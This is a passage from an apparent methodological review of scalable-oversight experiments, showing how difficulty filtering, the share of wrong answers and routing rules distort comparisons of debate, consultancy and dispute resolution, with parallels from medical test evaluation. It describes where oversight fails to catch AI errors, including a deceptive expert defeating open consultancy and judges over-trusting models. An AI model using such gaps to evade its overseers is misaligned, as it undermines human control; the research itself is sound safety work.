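The stricter rule makes it easy to beat the unaided baseline. Judges working alone had to choose among all the options, and on GPQA they did no better than random guessing. A judge who knew only which two answers were in dispute, and tossed a coin between them, would score 50%. Debate's 49.2% is almost 30 points above the unaided baseline but no better than the coin toss. Jiang and colleagues do not compare debate with a coin toss.

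They cite the gap between the experts' and judges' accuracy as confirmation that the experts were more capable. The experts surely were, but these scores can't show it, because when exactly one expert is right on every question, their average accuracy must be 50%. Two models that guessed at random would also average 50% on the questions where exactly one of them guessed correctly.

A more demanding comparison is a judge who always follows the stronger expert. An overseer could find out which expert is stronger from a sample of questions with known answers. Disagreement resolution scored 7.9 points lower than always following the stronger expert for GPT-4o and Claude, and 2.7 points higher for GLM and Kimi, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

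The averages hide a large difference between tests. On GPQA, disagreement resolution beat the stronger expert by 6 to 12 points with every combination of judge and expert pair. On the other two tests, it scored below the stronger expert in seven of eight combinations. It did worst when GPT-4o and Claude discussed Humanity's Last Exam, scoring about 38%. Always following GPT-4o, the weaker expert, would have scored 36%.

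Jiang and colleagues also ran the comparison on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that the two experts were right about equally often, so always following one expert would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate about 42%. This is better evidence that the discussions added something, since the judge could not have gained by favouring one expert. Debate's score below 50% means that judges sided with the wrong expert more often than the right one, or sometimes chose neither answer.

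Under disagreement resolution, the result depended almost entirely on the experts rather than the judge, much as in the OpenTrust example. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. The accuracy figures imply that about 35% of the disputes ended with both experts agreeing on the wrong answer, which removed the disagreement that had been the only visible sign of a problem.

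Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, disagreement resolution, depends little on the judge, and they assume that the experts reason honestly. They also found that, for GPT-4o and Claude, the protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each test but trailed it by about 3 to 4 points with the stronger judges.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how many questions the experts answered before filtering, so the overall gain is unknown. On the 126 GPQA questions where GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, disagreement resolution beat debate by 9.8 points on average. The overall advantage would be smaller, assuming the two methods score the same on undisputed questions. If the experts had answered all 448 GPQA questions, the disputed ones would be 28% of the pool and the advantage would be 2.7 points. If they had answered only the 198 Diamond questions, the disputed ones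 would be 64% of the pool and the advantage would be 6.2 points.

The experts' scores on the full pool would be enough to work out the missing share. Where both experts are right or both are wrong, their scores are equal. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the questions that exactly one of them got right:

difference over the pool = share of such questions × difference on those questions.

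Still, there is a good case for using natural disputes. Many debate experiments assign the answers, so an expert may have to defend one it would not have given. Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreements that arise naturally may be closer to real use, though they concede that these are less certain to have a clearly correct answer. That argument supports keeping every dispute, including those in which neither expert is right, because an overseer would face them too.

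### Rechecking only the disputes

Medical researchers have met a similar problem when comparing a new test for an infection with an imperfect reference test. In discrepant analysis, they run a third test only on the samples where the first two disagree, then use its result to decide who was infected. According to *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), this overstates the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and its specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). The bias remains even if the third test is perfect.

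Suppose a new test and an existing one each detect 80 of 100 infected people, and neither ever gives a false positive. Both miss the same 10 people, and each misses another 10 whom the other detects. A perfect third test, used only on the 20 people the first two disagree about, confirms that they are infected. The researchers then count 90 infected people, of whom the new test detected 80, so they estimate its sensitivity at 89% instead of the true 80%. The bias would be smaller if the two tests' errors were independent, because they would both miss only four people and the estimate would be 83%.

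The procedure favours the new test because every dispute initially counts against it, so rechecking disputes can lower its apparent error count but never raise it. The agreed results still count as correct, although nobody has checked them.

*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* provides a real example. This new test for sexually transmitted infections disagreed with the reference results on 53 of 313 samples. Researchers retested 52 of those, and the retest supported the new test in 34 cases. For chlamydia, the published counts imply that retesting raised the measured sensitivity from 67% to 77% and the specificity from 97% to 100%. Some of that rise may come from correcting reference errors, but researchers cannot tell how much because they retested only samples on which the two disagreed.

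The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts usually advise against discrepant analysis because of this bias. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the safer approach of publishing the results of retesting disputed samples without using them to recalculate the test's accuracy.

A test maker who rechecks answer keys only where a strong model disagrees with them introduces the same bias. The corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it, because any error the model shares with the key stays in place. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using answer keys that did not depend on their experts, but an overseer in real use has no such key. In the pool of 1,000 questions above, an overseer who settled all 310 disputes correctly and trusted every agreed answer would believe all 1,000 answers were right, when 90 were wrong.

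### Routing by confidence

An overseer with only one AI expert can use the AI's confidence in place of disagreement between models. In confidence routing, the overseer accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the remaining questions to people.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters and an AI rater with a search engine separately judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so low confidence meant that its verdicts often differed between runs.

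The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, and the AI's verdict was right 60.5% of the time. Using the human verdicts on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The identity gives the same 1.6-point gain, because the human raters' 10.8-point advantage applies only to the 280 sentences, which are 14.6% of the set (0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6).

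This check misses confident errors, just as a check for disagreement misses shared errors. The published accuracies imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 125 of these, more than half, were sentences that the system would not have sent to a person.

The gain of 1.6 points may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold from those that worked best on the same 1,918 sentences. The bias is probably small, since routing beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds.

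Accuracy on the whole set rose from 89.3% with unassisted raters to 91.3% with raters who could also see search results and evidence that the AI had found. But the unassisted raters had worked in an earlier round, and raters improved with practice. In a later round, accuracy on the whole set was 90.3% with unassisted raters, so practice could explain about half of the rise. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Before that round, among raters who worked at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. That 4-point gain amounts to 0.6 points over the whole set.

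Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate, in which raters saw one AI argument for each verdict. It did not significantly improve accuracy on the 280 sentences, perhaps partly because of how they were selected. Choosing sentences on which the AI was unsure made the AI, which served as the expert in these debates, less accurate than the raters, so its arguments could help them less.

The follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a less favourable result. It set the routing thresholds on one part of its data and measured accuracy on the remaining 952 questions, which came from eight datasets. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending these questions to people would have lowered accuracy on the whole set by 1.2 points.

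Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on the 122 questions to 38.3%. That is 9.9 points better than unaided people but only 0.6 points better than the AI. Using the assisted people's answers to these questions instead of the AI's would therefore have added less than 0.1 point over the whole set. The gain over unaided people was significant where the AI was right (17.4 points) but not where it was wrong (5.3 points). Even the best routing rule raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

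Perfect routing would have gained much more, reaching about 78% accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Confidence was a poor way to identify those questions. On the three datasets about detecting deception, it predicted the AI's errors no better than chance.

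## How the share of wrong answers changes results and judges

In practice, an overseer usually sees an answer that the expert has chosen and must decide whether to accept it. A capable expert is right most of the time, but selecting difficult questions raises the share of wrong answers. For example, Jain and colleagues' AI rater was wrong on 12% of all sentences and on 40% of those where it was least confident. A protocol that helps on the least confident sentences can do harm on the full set.

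### Sensitivity, specificity and the break-even share

A judge's sensitivity is the share of the expert's wrong answers that the judge rejects. Specificity is the share of the expert's right answers that the judge accepts. Let *q* be the share of the expert's answers that are wrong. On two-option questions, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so

accuracy = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × specificity.

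A protocol that makes a judge more suspicious might lead the judge to reject 15 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 5 points more of the right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | From wrong answers caught | From right answers rejected | Protocol gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 points | −2.5 points | +5 points |
| 25% | +3.75 points | −3.75 points | 0 points |
| 10% | +1.5 points | −4.5 points | −3 points |
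| 5% | +0.75 points | −4.75 points | −4 points |

The protocol breaks even when the share of wrong answers equals

loss in specificity ÷ (gain in sensitivity + loss in specificity),

which here is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%.

A fairly mild filter can move an experiment across that line. If the expert is wrong on 10% of the pool and the filter is three times as likely to keep those questions as the others, the share of wrong answers rises to 25%. If the filter is nine times as likely, the share rises to 50%. This imaginary protocol would gain 2.9 points on those of Jain and colleagues' sentences where the AI was least confident, and lose 2.5 points over the whole set.

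If experimenters report a judge's sensitivity and specificity, readers can work out the accuracy for whatever share of wrong answers they expect and decide how much each kind of error matters. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even share in the example falls from 25% to about 6%. Reporting sensitivity also reveals when a judge accepts every answer, as in the OpenTrust example, because that judge's sensitivity is zero even if its accuracy is high.

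Longer reviews tend to catch more false claims (higher sensitivity) but also reject more true ones (lower specificity). In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a review in which the judge runs a series of checks, rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed. They set separate limits on accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, because each extra check is another chance to reject a claim, whether it is true or false.

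Suppose each check independently exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and mistakenly fails a right answer 3% of the time, and an answer is rejected if it fails any check. Going from one check to five raises sensitivity from 30% to 83% and lowers specificity from 97% to 86%. Accuracy rises from about 64% to 85% if half of the answers are wrong, but falls from 90% to 86% if a tenth are wrong.

### Judges who know that the model is usually right

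In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had earlier answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

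Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with the model and then answered again. Before the discussion, a randomly chosen half also read arguments that the model wrote for both options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants' first answers | 55% |
| After discussion | 69% |
| After discussion, with arguments for both options | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and neither group beat the model. However, participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a planned test. They note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with model judges, which did better with debate where the overseen model was wrong but worse where it was right, a loss the human judges did not show.

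The overall result depends heavily on the choice of 75% as the share of correct answers. If the arguments had no effect on specificity, the 4-point difference between the groups came entirely from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, and the difference on those questions was about 16 points. In a test where the model was wrong half the time, the same effect would raise the overall result by about 8 points.

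The published figures also allow a rough comparison with accepting every answer the model gives. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a sensitivity of about 38%. Their average accuracy of 71% implies a specificity of about 82%. With a quarter of the model's answers wrong, participants scored 4 points below what they would have scored by accepting every answer. If half had been wrong, the same two rates would give an accuracy of 60%, 10 points above accepting every answer. The two approaches would be equally accurate if about 32% of the answers were wrong.

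Twenty of those 72 correct verdicts did not come from catching an error, because the model supported the correct answer during the discussion after choosing the wrong one earlier. Questions had been counted as the model's errors based on a single earlier answer, and some of those errors disappeared when participants asked again. In 40 other cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both.

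In the second experiment, judges had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. That half scored 73%, and the other half 74%. Specialists judged that, when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

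After their research, participants in both groups trusted the model's answer more than before, even when it was wrong. One said they leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the average for such a small group is uncertain.

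In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, Recchia and colleagues also reanalyse Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove this explanation. If their explanation is correct, part of the 18-point gain came from trusting a model that was right about two-thirds of the time.

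### Why consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time by design. Choosing questions by difficulty cannot change that share, but it can make the wrong answers easier or harder to defend.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the expert choose which answer to defend. A researcher from the debate experiments replied with two reasons for fixing the split between right and wrong answers. Without a fixed split, a judge could match a good model's accuracy by trusting the model. Debate between two assigned answers offers no such shortcut, so the two protocols' accuracies would not be comparable. The second reason was that a protocol's contribution is easiest to see when the judge starts with almost no information.

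The even split is also statistically efficient. Recchia and colleagues point out that it gives an experiment equal power to detect effects on right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of about 50% reviews 400 answers. The standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about 8 points if 40 of the answers are wrong, and 3.5 points if 200 are.

Roger objects that assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline. In open consultancy, developers train the expert to choose an answer and defend it as convincingly as possible. If the truth is usually easier to defend, this training rewards the expert for choosing it. Roger argues that debate researchers should show that their protocol beats this simpler method.

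The researcher from the debate experiments replied that the fair comparison would let the expert choose its answer in debate too. Another commenter doubted that the truth is easier to defend when nobody argues back, since a non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational. If falsehoods are as convincing as the truth, a deceptive expert can make open consultancy fail on every question, while assigned consultancy would still be right about half the time.

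Recchia and colleagues also object that an experiment with a 50/50 split cannot show whether judges become less careful once they know that a model is usually right. They wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the expert.

The even split is realistic for some uses. The same researcher expected overseers to concentrate on likely errors, which would move the share of wrong answers back towards half. Half of the experts' answers in Jiang and colleagues' disputes were wrong too. But an overseer who runs a protocol on every answer from a good model will encounter a much smaller share of wrong answers.

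Experimenters can report sensitivity and specificity for debate as well, if they record which answer the expert would have given when asked directly. Kenton and colleagues did this in what they call open debate. Without that record, experimenters can't tell which of the two assigned answers an overseer would have received.

### How the mix changes judges

The break-even formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of wrong answers, *q*, changes, but a sensible judge would require stronger evidence of an error when errors are rarer. To be right as often as possible, a judge should overrule the expert only if the evidence is more than (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. When half of the answers are wrong, any evidence that favours an error is enough. When a tenth are wrong, the evidence must favour an error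 by more than nine to one, and when a hundredth are wrong, by more than 99 to one.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people shift in this direction. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in images and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target.

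Radiologists show a similar pattern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw during screening showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
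|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, the readers also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because they would expect radiologists to try harder with what seemed to be real patients.

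Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a larger shift in false alarms. Three radiologists, who were not told the share of cancers, read 758 mammograms from past screening, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Sensitivity was 81%, compared with 61% in the original screening, and specificity was 67%, compared with 98%. The new readers caught 75 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. They were different people from the original readers and could not see earlier images or the patients' histories, so prevalence may explain only part of the change.

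Other studies found little effect. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) screened 11,247 abstracts for *Systematic review* and found only three studies that varied the share of abnormal cases. In one, raising the share from 20% to 60% increased sensitivity from 60% to 75%, but that study had only 24 cases and six readers. The other two came from a group led by David Gur, which varied the share between 2% and 28% in chest images and found no significant effect on accuracy.

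Some researchers changed only the share of abnormal cases that readers of medical images expected. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) showed 13 trainee radiologists the same ten videos of the colon three times. Five videos contained a polyp, but the trainees heard that the share of abnormal cases was 20%, 50% or 80%. They found 71%, 86% and 75% of the polyps respectively, so detection did not rise steadily with the expected share. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest images twice, each time after hearing a different figure for the number of abnormal images. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but their eye movements did. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior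 probability* reports that readers in two such studies spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected few abnormal ones and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The studies with the largest effects compared very rare targets with common ones, or ordinary screening with a set in which half the cases were cancer. Those that changed only readers' expectations kept the true share of positive cases at half, so what readers saw may have outweighed what they had been told. Some null results also come from a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity over every possible threshold. A reader who becomes more willing to raise an alarm but no better at recognising disease will score the same. Evans and colleagues note that Gur's group later reanalysed its data and found changes in readers' confidence that fit such a shift.

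None of these readers was judging answers from an AI. If judges in oversight experiments behave the same way, a test in which half the answers are wrong will overstate how many errors they would catch when errors are rare, and may understate how many right answers they would accept. Using the test's sensitivity and specificity in the formula with a smaller *q* would then correct only part of the difference. For example, based on the laboratory session run by Evans and colleagues, we would expect radiologists to miss 12% of cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%.

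### Reversing first impressions

A difficulty filter can also raise the score of a judge who distrusts their first impression. In the worked example of regression to the mean, new people answered 35.7% of the kept items correctly. If those items have two options, a judge who always picks the opposite of their first impression will score 64.3%, a gain of 28.6 points that requires no understanding of the questions or the expert's arguments.

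When most first answers are wrong, a protocol can raise accuracy even if judges don't reverse all of them. If it unsettles judges so that they switch a random 30% of their first answers, accuracy rises from 35.7% to 44.3%. Tossing a coin would raise it to 50%. In the most extreme case, the set contains only two-option questions that a model judge has just got wrong. If the model repeats its first answers, reversing them scores 100%.

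A judge who rejects a first impression on a question with *k* options must still choose among the other *k* − 1. If the first impression is right with probability *p* and the judge chooses among the other options at random, accuracy is (1 − *p*) ÷ (*k* − 1). This is higher than *p* only if *p* is below 1 ÷ *k*, the accuracy of random guessing. On four-option questions with the same 35.7% starting accuracy, rejecting every first impression would lower accuracy to 21.4%.

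Judges could learn from feedback to reverse their first impressions. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, says that judges find out whether they were right and calls this "effectively training the human judge". On the two-option items in the example, a judge's first impression is wrong almost two times in three. If errors are independent, 86% of judges will have had a wrong first impression on more than half of their first 20 questions. They could start favouring the less obvious answer without consciously noticing the pattern.

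Feedback has changed people's thresholds in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked added bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. On ordinary questions, first impressions might be right 70% of the time, and a judge who kept reversing them would then score 30%.

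Judges in the reading debates could have gained little by reversing their answers. Unaided human judges scored 60% in Khan and colleagues' experiment and at least 63% in Parrish and colleagues', so reversing every answer would have lowered their scores. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48%, so reversal could have added at most about 4 points, far less than debate added. Michael and colleagues' judges began most debates with close to 50% confidence in either answer, so they had little to reverse.

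Even if judges average above 50%, they could still use a narrower version of the strategy. They might be wrong more often than right on a kind of question they can recognise, such as one where a single option matches a familiar phrase, and learn to reverse only those answers. To test for this, researchers would need the judges' unaided answers to each question, sorted by how confident the judges were or by how obvious one option looked.

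## How gains and rankings of protocols depend on difficulty

Even when researchers know exactly how hard every item is, a protocol's measured gain depends on which items they keep. The ranking of protocols can also depend on this choice, because one protocol may do better than another on hard items and worse on the rest.

### The logistic curve

Test designers often describe the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve:

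chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where *d* is the judge's ability minus the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, from 90% to 96%, or from 10% to 23%.

A protocol that adds one unit of ability therefore gains 23 points on medium-difficulty items, 6 on easy ones and 13 on hard ones. Filtering out items the judge gets right 90% of the time makes the protocol look better, but a stricter filter that leaves only items the judge gets right 10% of the time makes it look worse again.

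Guessing shrinks the gain further. On two-option questions, a judge who doesn't know the answer still guesses right half the time, so a common version of the curve starts at 50%. The rise from 10% to 23% then becomes a rise from 55% to 62%.

### A test as a spread of difficulties

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a test as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let Δ(*z*) be the difference in accuracy between two models on items of difficulty *z*. A test *B* averages Δ over its own items, which gives the observed difference D_B. The researcher wants D_μ, the average over a target distribution of difficulties, μ. The two can differ by only so much:

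|D_B − D_μ| ≤ *L* × W₁.

*L* is the fastest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that items must move along the scale to turn the test's distribution into the target. If the true difference between the models is larger than *L* × W₁, the test must rank them in the right order.

Sun and colleagues used W₁ to measure how far the item difficulties in 25 popular tests were from an even spread. For most of the tests, they had 12 models answer each item up to 32 times and estimated difficulty with the logistic curve. Ten of the 25 tests had a W₁ of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was furthest from even at 0.178, and GPQA Diamond had a W₁ of 0.080.

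On the logistic curve, accuracy changes by at most 25 points per unit of difficulty, so *L* could be as high as 150 points if a test's scale covers six units. At a distance of 0.10, the bound would then allow a distortion of 15 points. Most real distortions will be much smaller, because Δ rarely changes that fast over the whole scale.

The bound also assumes that the difference between the models depends only on difficulty, so it does not cover distortion caused by a change in the mix of subjects.

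### When the ranking reverses

Sun and colleagues write about models, but the same mathematics applies to two oversight protocols. Suppose that difficulty, *z*, is evenly spread from 0 to 1 in the target population, and that debate's lead over consultancy is 20*z* − 12 points. Debate then does 12 points worse than consultancy on the easiest items, perhaps because it makes the judge doubt answers they already had right, and 8 points better on the hardest.

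| Items kept | W₁ from target | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −2 points |
| Harder half | 0.25 | +3 points |
| Hardest quarter | 0.375 | +5.5 points |

Consultancy is the better protocol over the whole population, but an experimenter who keeps only the harder half of the questions will report that debate is better. Here *L* is 20 points, so the bound on the shift for the harder half is 20 × 0.25 = 5 points, and the result shifted by exactly that much. The true difference between the protocols is only 2 points, so a shift within the bound can reverse their ranking.

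Filtering questions by difficulty can reverse the ranking of two protocols only if each does better than the other at some difficulties. If each protocol added a fixed amount of ability, the one that added more would do better at every difficulty, and filtering could change only the size of its lead.

Elasky and Nakasako found a possible case of the ranking reversing with difficulty in experiments published in February 2026. Weak models judged stronger models' solutions to coding problems and visual puzzles. On the hardest questions, debate between a proposer and a critic beat consultancy by 18.4 points in the accuracy of the answers, while consultancy led on medium and easy questions. However, consultancy led at every level of difficulty in the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

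The definition of "hard" also matters. In another format, two models each proposed a solution to a coding problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters assumes one of them must be right. An experimenter who kept only questions that both models fail would find consultancy far more accurate than debate.

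A filter can also hide a protocol's harm completely. Sun and colleagues prove that a test may miss a change in performance, however often each item is repeated, if the change is confined to a part of the difficulty scale no wider than the largest gap between the test's items. Eight of their 25 tests had a gap of at least 0.10. Keeping only the harder half of an evenly spread pool creates a gap of 0.5, so the harm that debate does to easy items in the example would not appear.

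### Whether an even spread is the right target

Sun and colleagues use an even spread as the default target when researchers don't know which difficulties matter. If a researcher knows only the average of Δ over the scale, the difference could lie mostly where an uneven target has little weight. The even spread is the only target that preserves the average wherever the difference lies. Sun and colleagues add that it isn't always the best choice, and that a known purpose should determine the target.

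Oversight researchers often know something about how a protocol will be used. An overseer who checks every answer from a coding assistant will see many routine tasks and a few very hard ones, while the mix will be harder for an overseer who checks only disputed answers. To support a claim about either overseer, it is better to match the mix of questions that overseer is expected to see than to spread questions evenly across difficulty levels.

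Whether a spread of difficulty is even also depends on the scale. For a judge whose ability is in the middle of a six-unit logistic scale, one unit covers items with unaided accuracy from 50% to 73%, and another covers items from 88% to 95%. An even spread gives both groups the same weight, although a protocol has far less room to help on the second. Sun and colleagues also estimate difficulty from models' answers, and a scale that is even for models may be uneven for human judges.

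An even spread of difficulty is still useful for a first comparison of protocols, since it includes questions where a protocol might do harm. Researchers who keep only hard questions assume that easy ones don't matter, and few defend that assumption.

### How the effect varies with the judge and the task

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested four models as judges, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing in every debate. On text tasks where the judge could see everything, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger expert to learn from. Only one of the four judges clearly benefited, so this is weak evidence that debate helps judges in a middle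 range of ability.

Elasky and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having two models judge the same transcripts for 976 coding problems. The first was Qwen3.5-35B, and the second was the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which had also written the arguments. Scores are out of 100 and use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong solutions.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
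|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |

Debate's lead fell by three-quarters because the stronger judge did better with consultancy. On the logistic curve, a stronger judge has the same effect as easier problems, so easier problems might shrink the lead similarly. The comparison is imperfect because easier problems would also help the critic.

Debate also did not add a fixed amount of ability. If we treat these scores as accuracies, a fixed gain would have brought the stronger judge to about 90. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. The critic's ability therefore seems to have set the level that judges reached, so judges closer to that level had less to gain. The advantage of Jiang and colleagues' dispute-resolution protocol over debate also appeared with the weakest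 judges.

A simpler prompt had a similar effect. When Elasky and colleagues removed the smaller judge's instructions to be sceptical, its consultancy score rose to 77.4 and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026). The table shows debate's lead, in macro-F1 points, over full consultancy and over a judge who saw only the proposed solution.

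| Expert and judge | Task | Lead over consultancy | Lead over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| | Mathematics | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| | Mathematics | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| | Mathematics | +3.4 | −5.0 |

For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy in mathematics because the consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score, from 75.0 when it saw only the solution to 68.2. The judge did just as well with only the solution as with debate. In code, the pair showed no apparent benefit from debate.

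The choice of metric also changes how the tasks compare. The stronger Qwen pair gained about as much over consultancy in mathematics as in code when measured by macro-F1, but it gained 2.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 in code when measured by plain accuracy.

Even within one experiment, looking only at an expert's mistakes selects for harder questions. When the critic was wrong, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 47% for the stronger Qwen pair and 52% for the weaker one. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes and those it makes are probably on harder questions. The lower recall therefore may not mean that better critics mislead judges more. Kenton and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than against those assigned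 one.

### Range restriction

When researchers study only a narrow range of one variable, its relationship with another can look weaker or take a different shape. Statisticians call this range restriction. A difficulty filter restricts the range of questions, which changes how accuracy appears to depend on the judge's ability.

The table uses the logistic curve with no guessing for three judges and a protocol that adds one unit of ability to each judge. The full pool is spread evenly over difficulties from −3 to 3. The hard items lie between 2 and 3, and the easy ones between −3 and −2.

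| Judge's ability | Unaided, full pool | Unaided, hard items | Gain, full pool | Gain, hard items | Gain, easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 22% | 1% | 13 points | 2 points | 19 points |
| 0 | 50% | 8% | 15 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 78% | 38% | 10 points | 24 points | 1 point |

The middle judge scores 28 points higher than the weakest on the full pool, but only 7 points higher on the hard items. From the hard items alone, ability would seem to matter little among weaker judges.

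The effect on claims about scaling is more serious. Although the protocol gives every judge the same help, an experimenter with only hard items would conclude that it works best for strong judges and will become more useful as judges improve. With only easy items, they would conclude that it works best for weak judges and will soon be unnecessary.

Filtering also limits correlations. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the highest possible correlation between a right-or-wrong item and the total score falls as the share of correct answers moves away from 50%. If total scores follow a bell curve, the limit is about 0.80 for an item that half of the judges get right and below 0.60 for one that a tenth get right. A weak correlation on a filtered test may therefore be due to the filter.

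Unfiltered tests can have too few hard items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated that the hardest items in 11 tests rarely exceed 1.0 on the difficulty scale, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. On the simple logistic curve, a model with an ability of 3 gets an item of difficulty 1 right 88% of the time, so a much better model can gain at most 12 percentage points on it. Comparing such models requires hard items, but a test with only hard items is poor at distinguishing weaker models.

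One way to study scaling is to compare protocols at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, instead of on a fixed set of questions. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Elasky and colleagues, 2025) did this for four games, measuring ability with Elo ratings, a logistic scale best known from chess. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every protocol did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

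### Performance gap recovered

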